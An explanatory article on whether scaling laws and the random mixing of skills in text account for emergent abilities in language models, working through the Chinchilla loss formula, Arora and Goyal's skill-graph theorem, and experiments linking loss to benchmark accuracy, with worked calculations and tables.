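# Whether scaling laws and the skill mixture of text explain the emergence of complex skills in language models

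## Loss, scaling laws and the meanings of emergence

A language model is a computer program, usually a large neural network, that estimates how likely each possible next piece of a text is, given what came before. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. A model predicts text better when it has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns from more text, and the improvement follows simple formulas called scaling laws. Specific abilities improve less regularly. Three-digit addition, for instance, can be missing from every small model in a family and present in the large ones, which researchers call emergence. It is not obvious how emergence fits with the scaling laws, especially how steady progress at prediction could produce abilities that require several skills at once.

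### Next-token prediction and loss

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the natural logarithm of one over the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. This penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2, and 4.6 for 1/100. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, measured in nats per token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss.

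Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle on to make some", and that 60 percent of the people who might have written those words would continue with *tea*, 30 percent with *coffee* and 10 percent with *soup*, counting each word as one token. A model that gives the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.92 nats when the next word is tea or coffee and 1.61 nats when it is soup. Its average loss, weighted by how often each word comes next, is 0.99 nats. A perfect model, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would still have an average loss of 0.90 nats, because writers differ and you can't tell from the text so far which of them is writing. That 0.90 nats is the irreducible loss. The other 0.09 nats is the first model's excess loss, which comes from the errors in its probabilities.

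If p(w) is the true probability of the next word w and q(w) is the model's, the irreducible part of the loss is the entropy, the sum of p(w) log(1/p(w)) over all words, and the excess part is the sum of p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)), which is never negative. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal base their theory on this split in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), and point out that nobody can compute the excess loss from a body of text alone. The text shows only the word one writer chose, not what other writers would have chosen, so a high penalty may reflect a bad model or a surprising sentence. Researchers can instead train many models, see how the loss falls, and estimate the level at which it would stop falling.

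### The Chinchilla law

The best-known estimate comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to their final losses. Chinchilla, the model they built on the strength of the results, gave the law its name. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, Arora and Goyal print it as

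L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant stands for the irreducible loss, the entropy of the text itself. The term in N is there because even a perfectly trained network of limited size falls short of the ideal predictor, and the term in D because training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample. (Hoffmann and colleagues give the constant as 1.69 in their own appendix. The discrepancy shifts the total loss and leaves the excess loss alone.)

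Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is therefore 0.083 and its data term 0.163, which gives an excess loss of about 0.25 nats per token and a total of about 1.86. Increasing both N and D tenfold roughly halves the excess loss, the part that depends on the model, to about 0.12. The total falls by less than 7 percent, to 1.73, because nearly all of it is a constant that is the same for every model, however capable. Someone who watched only the total would hardly expect such a small change to turn a poor reader into a good one.

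Arora and Goyal raise this point to explain how such a small improvement in loss could change a model's behaviour so much. Their explanation depends on a further claim, that a model's misunderstandings lie in the excess loss. The arithmetic alone shows only that a large change is possible. Training compute grows roughly as the product of N and D, so halving the excess loss by increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times the compute.

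How far can one trust the figures? Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published plot and fitted the formula again. They obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The Chinchilla team later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. The published data exponent was also rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The new constants change the worked example as follows.

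| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed above | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| 2022, as printed above | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| 2024 re-fit | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 2024 re-fit | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.07 | 1.89 |

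The old formula, with its constant of 1.69, and the new one give total losses for Chinchilla within about 2 percent of each other, but their estimates of the excess loss differ by more than a third. The data can therefore determine the total quite well while leaving its division into constant and excess much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their constant, which is a fifth of the excess loss their formula implies for Chinchilla. The proportional fall in excess loss depends less on the choice of constants, since under either set, increasing both model size and training data tenfold cuts the excess by roughly half or more.

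Later work has added to the doubts about the law's fitted constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training results from the literature, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the equally good fits differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) upheld the original guidance on how to divide compute between model size and data.

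The shape of the formula is also open to question. Adding a term in N to a term in D implies that more data helps a small model as much as a large one. At Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated the interaction between N and D directly and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding the constant. For models beyond the fitted range in both size and data, this cut the average error from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent on their own grid of training runs, though on a second grid the two formulas did about equally well (2.5 and 2.3 percent). On a total loss near 1.9 nats, a 5 percent error is about 0.1 nats, as much as the whole excess loss of a very large model.

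This means that any claim about the exact scale at which an ability should appear has a wide margin of error. It doesn't overturn Arora and Goyal's use of the law, because they need only its general form, in which excess loss falls as an inverse power of size and data. Videau and colleagues' formula also has that form.

### Three meanings of emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made "emergence" a common word in this field with their survey *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they infer that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations,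 at 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. OpenAI suspected that the architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

That definition makes two claims. It says that an ability is absent from small models but present in large ones, and that its appearance could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. The first can be true without the second, because the ability may grow steadily in between and leave a trend to extend. But Wei and colleagues themselves warn that all-or-nothing scoring may disguise gradual gains. Unpredictability, unlike absence from small models, therefore depends partly on what the forecaster chose to plot.

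Arora and Goyal use "emergence" in a milder sense, to mean that performance on a broad range of language tasks improves together as models and data grow. They write that the improvement can look abrupt when scale is plotted on a logarithmic axis but is gradual for most tasks, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". A proof that competence must increase as loss falls would establish slow emergence, but it would not explain why GPT-3 began to add at one particular size.

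"Emergence" can also describe a change in a single model during training, without comparing small and large models. An ability may be absent for thousands of steps and then appear within a short stretch, while the loss keeps falling as before. Any large gain over a small range of scale or training can be called a "jump", so that "emergence" can cover both gradual and sudden cases.

### Steps, data and model size

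A jump is always a jump along some axis, and researchers use three of them: training steps, amount of data and model size.

The training-steps axis follows a single model tested at intervals, while the data axis compares finished models of equal size trained on different amounts of text. The two are easy to confuse because a model that sees each text once takes in more data with every step. Hoffmann and colleagues show why they should be kept separate. Developers shrink the size of each adjustment to the model on a schedule that ends when training is due to end, and a model tested early in a run planned for 130 billion tokens has a higher loss than one whose schedule was designed to finish at that point. The D in the Chinchilla law therefore refers to the data used in a completed run, not the data a model has seen partway through training.

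Each point on a plot of performance against model size is a separately trained network, and there are usually few points. PaLM's success on Word in Context appears between the models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, a tenfold gap in compute. Performance may have jumped at some size within that gap or risen gradually across it, and two points are too few to tell which.

Many published graphs use training compute instead, which depends on both model size and the amount of training data. This choice can greatly change where a threshold appears. Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but used about the same training compute because it was trained on far more text. In the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, above-chance performance on groups of subjects from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, appears at 280 billion parameters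 for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, but at 5 × 10^23 operations for both.

A jump in ability over training time does not imply a jump as the amount of data increases. If every model acquires an ability abruptly, but at a moment that varies from run to run, each training curve will show a jump, while the average over many finished models will rise gradually with the amount of data.

### The question and two derivations

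The question is whether scaling laws and the way ordinary text mixes skills together explain why complex skills emerge, and whether they explain gradual emergence, jumps or both. A scaling law alone cannot settle this, because it describes average loss. An excess loss of 0.25 nats per token could mean 0.25 nats on every token, or 2.5 nats on one token in ten and none on the rest. Models with such different errors would have different abilities. The link between the average and particular skills has to come from the skill mixture, meaning how often text requires each skill and which skills it requires together.

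Arora and Goyal assume that understanding a passage requires several skills drawn at random from a large set, and that a model's errors on comprehension questions fall in proportion to its excess loss. They prove that, under these assumptions, competence on most skills improves as the loss falls, and that after some further scaling their guarantee for combinations of skills becomes as strong as the one for individual skills.

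Eric Michaud and colleagues assume that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, that some quanta help predict text far more often than others, and that training adds the most useful ones first. Under these assumptions, the model learns each quantum suddenly, but its loss falls smoothly as a power law because it combines the small improvements from very many quanta.

Arora and Goyal assume the scaling law, so they do not need to explain how training works, whereas Michaud and colleagues try to derive it.

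Emergence "follows from" such assumptions if it can be derived from them, but a correct derivation supports its conclusion only as well as the assumptions are supported. If skills do not mix at random, or if knowledge does not come in indivisible units, real models may behave differently even though the mathematics is valid. Models may also behave as a theory predicts for reasons it leaves out, so a successful prediction is limited evidence for the theory, and each assumption needs its own test. Of the assumptions in Arora and Goyal's argument, the scaling law is by far the best supported by measurement. There is much less evidence that excess loss tracks failures of understanding, and without that assumption, halving excess loss from 0.25 to 0.12 nats would guarantee better prediction but not better comprehension.

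## From excess loss to errors of understanding

The first premise of Arora and Goyal's argument is that a model with less excess loss misunderstands less of what it reads. Their example comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who wrote in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, *they* could mean either group. A reader immediately picks the councilmen by drawing on knowledge that isn't in the sentence, namely that demonstrations can turn violent and that city councils dislike violence.

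Now we add the question "Who feared violence?" and offer the two groups as answers. The reader gives the councilmen a probability of 1, so the irreducible loss on this question is log 1, or 0. A model that gives each group a probability of 1/2 has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it excess. Arora and Goyal report that language models of about 2016 were roughly this confused by such sentences.

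Ordinary text does not include a question about who feared violence, and the word *they* is easy to predict whoever it refers to. Misreading the pronoun raises the model's loss a little later, when the text mentions, say, the council's fears. Arora and Goyal reason that ambiguous pronouns are so common that a model unable to resolve them will have excess loss in many places, and that scaling will therefore tend to eliminate these errors.

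Suppose that one token in 200 is a pronoun like the one in Winograd's sentence, and that each adds log 2 nats to the model's excess loss once. These pronouns would then account for 0.0035 nats per token, about 1.4 percent of the 0.25 nats of excess loss that the 2022 formula gives for Chinchilla. The excess loss could therefore halve while the model handled pronouns as badly as before. Winograd's sentence shows that misunderstanding produces excess loss, but the theory needs the converse, that reducing excess loss removes misunderstanding.

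### The tracking assumption

Arora and Goyal assume the converse. They imagine a process that inserts multiple-choice comprehension questions into passages at test time, and assume a model's average loss on the answers stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary text. The model only has to choose an answer, not predict the question. The process may tailor the questions to the model being tested, to expose its particular misunderstandings.

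For a model with an excess loss of 0.25 nats per token, the average loss per question would then lie between 0.23 and 0.28 nats. A model could reach 0.25 by being certain and right on 64 percent of two-choice questions and giving both answers equal probability on the other 36 percent. If it guessed at random on those, it would get 18 percent of all the questions wrong. Halving the excess loss would halve this error rate to 9 percent.

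The rest of the theory depends on that proportionality. Arora and Goyal count a passage as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2, which a 50-50 split on a single question is enough to exceed. If the average loss per passage is δ, at most a fraction 2δ of passages can fail, so halving the average loss halves this upper bound.

### A theorem about the next word

Arora and Goyal support the assumption by proving that a kind of comprehension question exists. If a model's excess loss at some position is ε, there is a two-choice question about the next word that the model answers wrongly with probability at most √(2ε).

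The proof constructs the question by dividing the vocabulary into two lists. List A contains every word that human writers use more often at that position than the model predicts, and list B contains all other words. The question is whether the next word belongs to A or B. No other division of the vocabulary gives a wider gap between the writers' probabilities and the model's, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that gap in terms of ε.

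In the earlier kettle example, list A contains only *tea*, the one word that writers chose more often than the model predicted. The gap is 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2. The excess loss was 0.088 nats, which gives a bound of 0.42.

That bound is twice as large as it needs to be. The usual form of Pinsker's inequality limits the gap to √(ε/2), which is 0.21 here and very close to the true value. Both bounds follow from an inequality in an earlier paper, *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020). The inequality concerns a weighted sum, over all words, of the differences between the writers' probabilities and the model's. The square of this sum is at most 2ε times the square of the largest weight. Weights of 1 on list A and 0 on list B give √(2ε). Weights of +1/2 on list A and −1/2 on list B halve the bound but leave the sum unchanged,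 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The larger bound still holds, so the slip is harmless.

Both bounds also apply to averages over many positions, because the average of several square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The more serious problem is that both shrink slowly. The table shows them as the excess loss halves twice, where each halving requires roughly a hundred times the training compute.

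| Excess loss (nats per token) | Relative compute | Bound √(2ε) | Bound √(ε/2) | Wrong answers in the coin-tossing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 71% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.125 | 100 | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 0.0625 | 10,000 | 35% | 18% | 4.5% |

The published bound at Chinchilla's excess loss is higher than the error rate from tossing a coin on every question. Halving either bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter of its value, so a theory based on the theorem alone would predict far slower progress than the one Arora and Goyal go on to develop.

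The bound contains a square root because writers disagree about the next word. In the kettle example the question has no right answer, and the bound limits only how far the model's probabilities differ from the writers'. Where people are certain which list the next word belongs to, the model's chance of error is at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is never more than ε. Winograd's question is of that kind, with a loss of log 2 and an error rate of exactly one half. So for questions with one clear answer, a low loss on the question guarantees a proportionately low error rate. It remains unproved that the loss on such questions follows the loss on the surrounding text, so it has to be assumed. Arora and Goyal call the theorem's questions "fairly artificial", and choosing between two lists of possible next words is very different from working out who feared violence.

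The 2020 paper by Saunshi and colleagues came closer to real tasks by treating text classification as sentence completion. To tell whether a film review is favourable, for example, they append "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words such as *good* and *boring*. They proved that a simple classifier that uses the model's predictions has a loss of at most τ + √(2B²ε/γ), where τ is the loss the classifier would have with perfect predictions. B is small when the words that indicate the class are likely to come next, and γ measures the share of ordinary text that resembles the task.

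That share greatly weakens the guarantee. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the text, a model could have 1,000 times the average excess loss on reviews and none elsewhere. With B equal to 1, the average excess loss would have to fall to 0.000005 nats to bring the second term down to 0.1. Saunshi and colleagues expected real errors to be spread more evenly than that, and their experiments supported the idea of completion. A classifier using only the probabilities that a small GPT-2 model gave to about 30 words classified film reviews with 85 percent accuracy. They also observed that the classification loss varied roughly as the square root of the excess loss, which is mild evidence against the two being proportional.

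### Averages over many tasks

Proof does not settle whether the link holds, so we have to rely on measurement. The best evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. For each set, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a large one with the same loss. Another 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

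Du and colleagues held the training text, the tokens and the architecture fixed. Two of the 12 sets are based on Winograd's sentence, and on these the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.988 in English and −0.972 in Chinese (−1 would be a perfect straight line). The correlation was weaker on school mathematics (−0.874 in English), where accuracy stayed at chance until the loss was quite low.

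Later work extends the result to models trained on the same text several times. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, repeated text and machine-generated paraphrases. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text, regardless of model size or kind of data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which the researchers chose their training methods by held-out loss alone and ran no benchmarks until the end. Their best combination of models then beat their best conventionally trained model by over 9 percent on average across three benchmarks.

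These results are strong evidence that lower loss generally goes with better comprehension. They are weaker evidence for the tracking assumption, because errors can fall linearly with loss without being proportional to excess loss. Proportionality also requires errors to reach zero just as excess loss does, and nobody knows exactly at what loss that happens. The two fits of the Chinchilla law disagree about the excess loss by far more than a factor of 1.1, so they can't be used to check a tolerance that fine.

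Benchmarks also use the same questions for every model, whereas Arora and Goyal allow different questions for each. This makes their assumption easier to satisfy and harder to refute. It also means that a model's competence, as they define it, may not match its score on a given benchmark.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Arora and Goyal concede in a footnote that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat in ability. More recent experiments show that the differences can be systematic, especially when the architecture changes.

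Many of the comparisons involve mixture-of-experts models. These contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding computation per token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss and improved results on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a scene. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, results improved only up to a certain number of experts. Beyond that number, the models assigned less probability to the correct solutions even as their training loss kept falling. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did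 better at reasoning, and neither further training by reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answering time eliminated this difference.

According to *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), mixture-of-experts models know more facts than conventional models with equal loss and reason about equally well. Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, found that factual knowledge was the ability that tracked loss. The two studies vary different things, so both may be right, but together they rule out any simple account of which abilities can be predicted from loss.

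In another design, the model passes its data through the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained such looped models and an ordinary 24-layer model of a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. The looped models predicted text less well, but on reasoning tasks they came close to the ordinary model and sometimes beat it, while storing as little as a sixth of the layers. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for looped versions of two other architectures.

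Training settings can have this effect too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. In one series of billion-parameter models, the standard value of 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3, but the model with 0.3 did better after further training on reasoning tasks. This result concerns how readily a model learns something new, which Arora and Goyal's theory does not cover. That ability matters for chatbots because developers train them further before release.

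Most of these cases fit with Du and colleagues' results, which came from models of a single design. Loss ranks models well when they differ only in size and amount of training, and less reliably when they differ in architecture or settings. If so, researchers would have to measure the factor linking loss to errors again for each new way of building models. The mathematics results are harder to explain this way, since Nakamura and colleagues changed only the number of experts and one ability still declined as the loss fell.

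### A single task

An average over many benchmarks can follow the loss closely even when scores on the individual benchmarks do not. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, seven models with 150 million parameters all had lower loss and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks than a baseline model, but the one with the lowest loss did not have the highest average accuracy. The researchers had started with ten benchmarks and dropped five that could not distinguish between models of that size.

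In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study. They tested whether performance on each task followed a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss, so that results from small models could be used to predict those of large ones. This held for 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied erratically, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

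Not all of the 28 tasks are evidence against the link between loss and understanding. When performance on a task rises abruptly, it still improves as the loss falls, even though forecasts fail to predict the rise. Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers run the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance changed direction in one set of experiments but improved steadily in another that used different prompts and a different number of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments only because the models' losses were too similar.

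Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a comparison between models. They tested models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions. The RedPajama models reached good performance sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on program code. This does not contradict Arora and Goyal, who claim competence only on passages drawn from the same distribution as the training text, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer performance on a particular benchmark from a published loss.

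A model can fail at even a simple task while its loss improves. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a reader expects *Mary*, the name that appears only once. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed this task through the training of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

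The model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. Its accuracy began near 50 percent, dropped to 31.7 percent at step 2,000, and later rose to almost 100 percent. In nine other training runs of the same size, with different starting weights, data order or seeds, accuracy also fell below chance, to 27.7 percent on average.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two components that develop at different times. Early in training, parts of the network already copy a repeated name into the prediction, but the part that later suppresses that name is almost inactive, so the model does worse than it would with neither component. When they transplanted the suppressing part from the fully trained model into the model at step 2,000, accuracy rose to 68.7 percent.

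At the model's worst point, its most likely next word was neither name on 98.67 percent of the prompts, so it rarely made the error of choosing the repeated name. The right name had an average probability of 1.2 percent and the repeated one 2.4 percent. Swapping those two figures would lower the loss on that word by about 0.7 nats. If one token in 10,000 were of this kind, the swap would lower the average loss by 0.00007 nats, which is negligible beside the fall of 0.59 nats between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

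As with names, the model's accuracy dipped when it had to recall a stated fact after a distracting one. It fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3,000, then recovered to 91.7 percent. Dahiya and Blondin did not establish such a dip for subject-verb agreement.

None of this refutes the tracking assumption, which concerns the average over all passages and would still hold if models got worse at a few tasks. But Arora and Goyal want a conclusion about particular skills. A model that fails on only a tenth of all passages may still fail on every passage that requires a certain skill, so the theory needs a further premise about how the required skills are distributed across passages.

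## Skills mixed in text, and why most of them must improve

Arora and Goyal supply that premise by assuming that each passage needs a random selection of skills. A small share of failed passages could ruin many skills only if those skills kept appearing together in the failures, and random selection makes that rare. In a talk titled *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora called these random combinations "the important point" of the theory.

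### The skill graph and competence

The skill graph has skills on one side and passages on the other, with a line from each passage to every skill a reader needs to answer its comprehension questions. In the basic version of the theory, each passage comes from the same number of skills, k, drawn independently with every skill equally likely, and an unknown process turns them into text. All passages count equally. The theory doesn't require a list of the skills, and there can be a great many of them as long as there are far more passages.

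Understanding Winograd's sentence about the councilmen might require five skills: resolving a pronoun, following the word *because*, and knowing something about city councils, permits and demonstrations. A model's competence on a skill is the share of passages requiring that skill on which it answers correctly, so its answer on this sentence would count towards its competence on all five.

If the model gets the passage wrong, the theory counts the error against all five skills. A model that interprets "permit" correctly but loses track of the pronoun is still marked wrong on permits. Arora and Goyal accept this because deciding which skill was at fault would require a mathematical account of what skills are and how they combine, which nobody has. As a result, competence understates ability. Suppose each passage needs eight skills and the model misapplies each of them, independently, 1.3 percent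 of the time. About 10 percent of passages then go wrong, so every skill has a recorded error rate of about 10 percent.

Researchers who measure skills on real benchmarks face the same problem. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o write step-by-step solutions to 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and name the skill used in each step. This let them compute a model's accuracy on all questions that share a skill. Low accuracy on one skill might come from another that often appears with it, so they also turned single steps into separate questions and checked whether models contradicted themselves when asked repeatedly. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their accuracy was low (a correlation of −0.675). Accuracy by skill is therefore an imprecise but still informative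 measure of a model's abilities, even though each error counts against every skill involved.

### The theorem

Let θ be the share of passages on which the model makes an error. Choose a share α of skills to leave out of the guarantee, say a fifth, and a number β greater than 1. Arora and Goyal's Theorem 8 states that at least a share 1 − α of skills have at most a share βθ of their passages in the error set, whenever

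D(βα‖α) > H(θ)/(kθ)

The right-hand side contains the binary entropy,

H(θ) = θ log(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log(1/(1 − θ)),

which measures how many different sets of passages could be the error set. The left-hand side is a relative entropy,

D(x‖α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)),

which measures how improbable it is that an event of probability α happens a share x of the time. It is the formula for excess loss from earlier, applied to two outcomes, and has nothing to do with the D that stands for training tokens. Arora and Goyal print the condition as a single longer inequality, which rearranges into this one.

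With α = 0.2, k = 8 and θ = 0.1, the smallest β that meets the condition is 3.07. So if a model fails on 10 percent of passages, at least 80 percent of skills have an error rate of at most about 31 percent.

### The counting proof

In a numerical example of the proof, a model fails on 100,000 of a million passages, and each passage has lines to k = 8 of 10,000 skills. The failed passages therefore have 800,000 lines to skills. Any 2,000 skills make up a fifth of the total, so one would expect a fifth of those lines, or 160,000, to lead to them. For these skills to average a 32.5 percent error rate, 520,000 of the lines, or 65 percent, would have to lead to them.

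For 100,000 passages and 2,000 skills chosen before the lines were drawn, the probability of such a lopsided result is about 2^−550,000. The exponent is 800,000 times D(0.65‖0.2), which is 0.69 with base-2 logarithms. But the theorem has to hold for every possible error set. There are about 2^469,000 ways to choose 100,000 passages from a million, and fewer than 2^10,000 ways to choose the skills. Multiplying the probability by these two counts gives an expected number of lopsided pairs below 2^−71,000, so the graph almost certainly contains none.

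With an error rate of 30 percent instead of 32.5, the probability for one pair rises to about 2^−441,000. The argument then fails because there are more than 2^441,000 possible error sets. The break-even point is about 31 percent. In general, the argument works when kθD(βα‖α) exceeds H(θ), which is the condition in the theorem. The number of ways to choose the skills does not appear in this condition because there are far more passages than skills.

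A real model has only one error set, but Arora and Goyal consider every possible one, including the worst, because nobody can tell in advance where a trained model will fail. The model's errors depend on the graph, since its training text came from the same skill mixture as the test. A model that has never learned to recognise irony, for example, fails on passages that require it. If failures fell on passages regardless of the skills involved, every skill would have an error rate close to 10 percent and the theorem would be unnecessary. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024), which studies the same kind of graph, makes a simpler assumption in part of its analysis, that the model learns each skill independently with the same probability.

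Even under random mixing with k = 8, a model could fail on every passage that needs any of 131 skills out of 10,000 and still fail on only a tenth of passages overall. The guarantee covers most skills, but it doesn't identify which ones. A covered skill also need not improve whenever the model does. As θ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the limit on the error rate for 80 percent of skills falls from 31 to 16 percent, but these need not be the same skills at both values of θ, and a particular skill may get worse in between. The dip in Pythia's handling of names is therefore compatible with the theorem.

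### What random mixing adds

The average error rate over skills can be found without assuming random mixing. If every skill is needed by equally many passages, and each failed passage counts as a failure for each of its k skills, then the average error rate is exactly θ, the fraction of passages failed, no matter which passages they are. Arora and Goyal warn against reasoning from averages and mark as incorrect an equation that relates the average failure rate of skills to the average loss on passages. But their equation has an extra factor of k, and without it the relation holds for any set of failed passages.

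If the average error rate is 10 percent, no more than a fifth of the skills can have error rates above 50 percent, because otherwise they alone would push the average over 10 percent. This follows from Markov's inequality, which gives a limit of θ/α for a share 1 − α of skills, where θ is the average error rate and α is the share of skills allowed to exceed the limit. Theorem 8 gives a tighter limit of 31 percent for the same four-fifths of skills.

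The limit of 50 percent could be reached only if every failed passage needed eight skills from the same fifth of the skills and none from the rest. Under random mixing, only about one passage in 390,000 is like that. The worst possible case is also milder than Theorem 8 allows. A passage needs 1.6 skills on average from any given fifth, though some need four or five. The most damaging error set consists of the tenth of passages that need the most skills from that fifth, 3.7 on average. That fifth then accounts for 46 percent of the skills needed in failed passages instead of 20 percent, so its error rate is 2.3 times the average, or 23 percent. Because passages far outnumber skills, these proportions are almost the same for every fifth.

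The table compares the three limits for 80 percent of skills. Arora and Goyal present their results as curves, so these figures are new calculations from the theorem's condition and the binomial distribution. A dash means the method gives no limit below 100 percent.

| Failed passages (θ) | Skills per passage (k) | Averaging alone | Theorem 8 | Exact worst case under random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
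| 5% | 8 | 25% | 16% | 13% |
| 10% | 2 | 50% | – | 35% |
| 10% | 4 | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 10% | 8 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 10% | 16 | 50% | 24% | 19% |
| 20% | 8 | – | 56% | 42% |
| 32% | 8 | – | 82% | 57% |
| 50% | 8 | – | – | 79% |

Arora and Goyal likewise found no valid values to plot for k = 2, where each passage uses two skills. The exact calculation shows that random mixing still helps a little in this case, so the missing values reflect a weakness of the proof. The proof overcounts because it multiplies an enormous number of possible error sets by a small probability.

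For individual skills, the mixing assumption roughly halves the limit that averaging gives, but even without it, most skills must do well once few passages fail. Mixing matters more when the guarantee must cover nearly all skills. For 95 percent of them, with θ = 0.1 and k = 8, averaging gives no limit, Theorem 8 gives a limit of 68 percent, and the exact worst case is 41 percent. Arora and Goyal also need random mixing for their results on combinations of skills.

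### The guarantee at the losses of real models

The 2022 formula puts Chinchilla's excess loss at 0.25 nats. At that loss, the tracking assumption allows the model to fail on up to 50 percent of passages if each has one question. With k = 8, Theorem 8 then gives an upper bound of 115 percent on the error rate for 80 percent of skills, which sets no limit. The bound falls below 100 percent only when θ, the share of passages the model fails on, is under about 0.41.

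A failure rate of half the passages is itself pessimistic. In the earlier example, where the model either knew the answer or tossed a coin, the same loss corresponded to failure on 36 percent of passages. The 2024 re-fit lowers the excess loss to 0.16 nats, which allows failure on at most 32 percent of passages. The theorem then limits the failure rate to 82 percent for 80 percent of skills. With either set of constants, a model could satisfy the theorem and still be very bad at most skills.

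A guaranteed θ of 0.1 requires an excess loss of 0.05 nats. To reach that loss by increasing Chinchilla's model size and training data by equal factors, developers would need about 45,000 times its training compute according to the 2022 constants, but about 600 times according to the re-fit.

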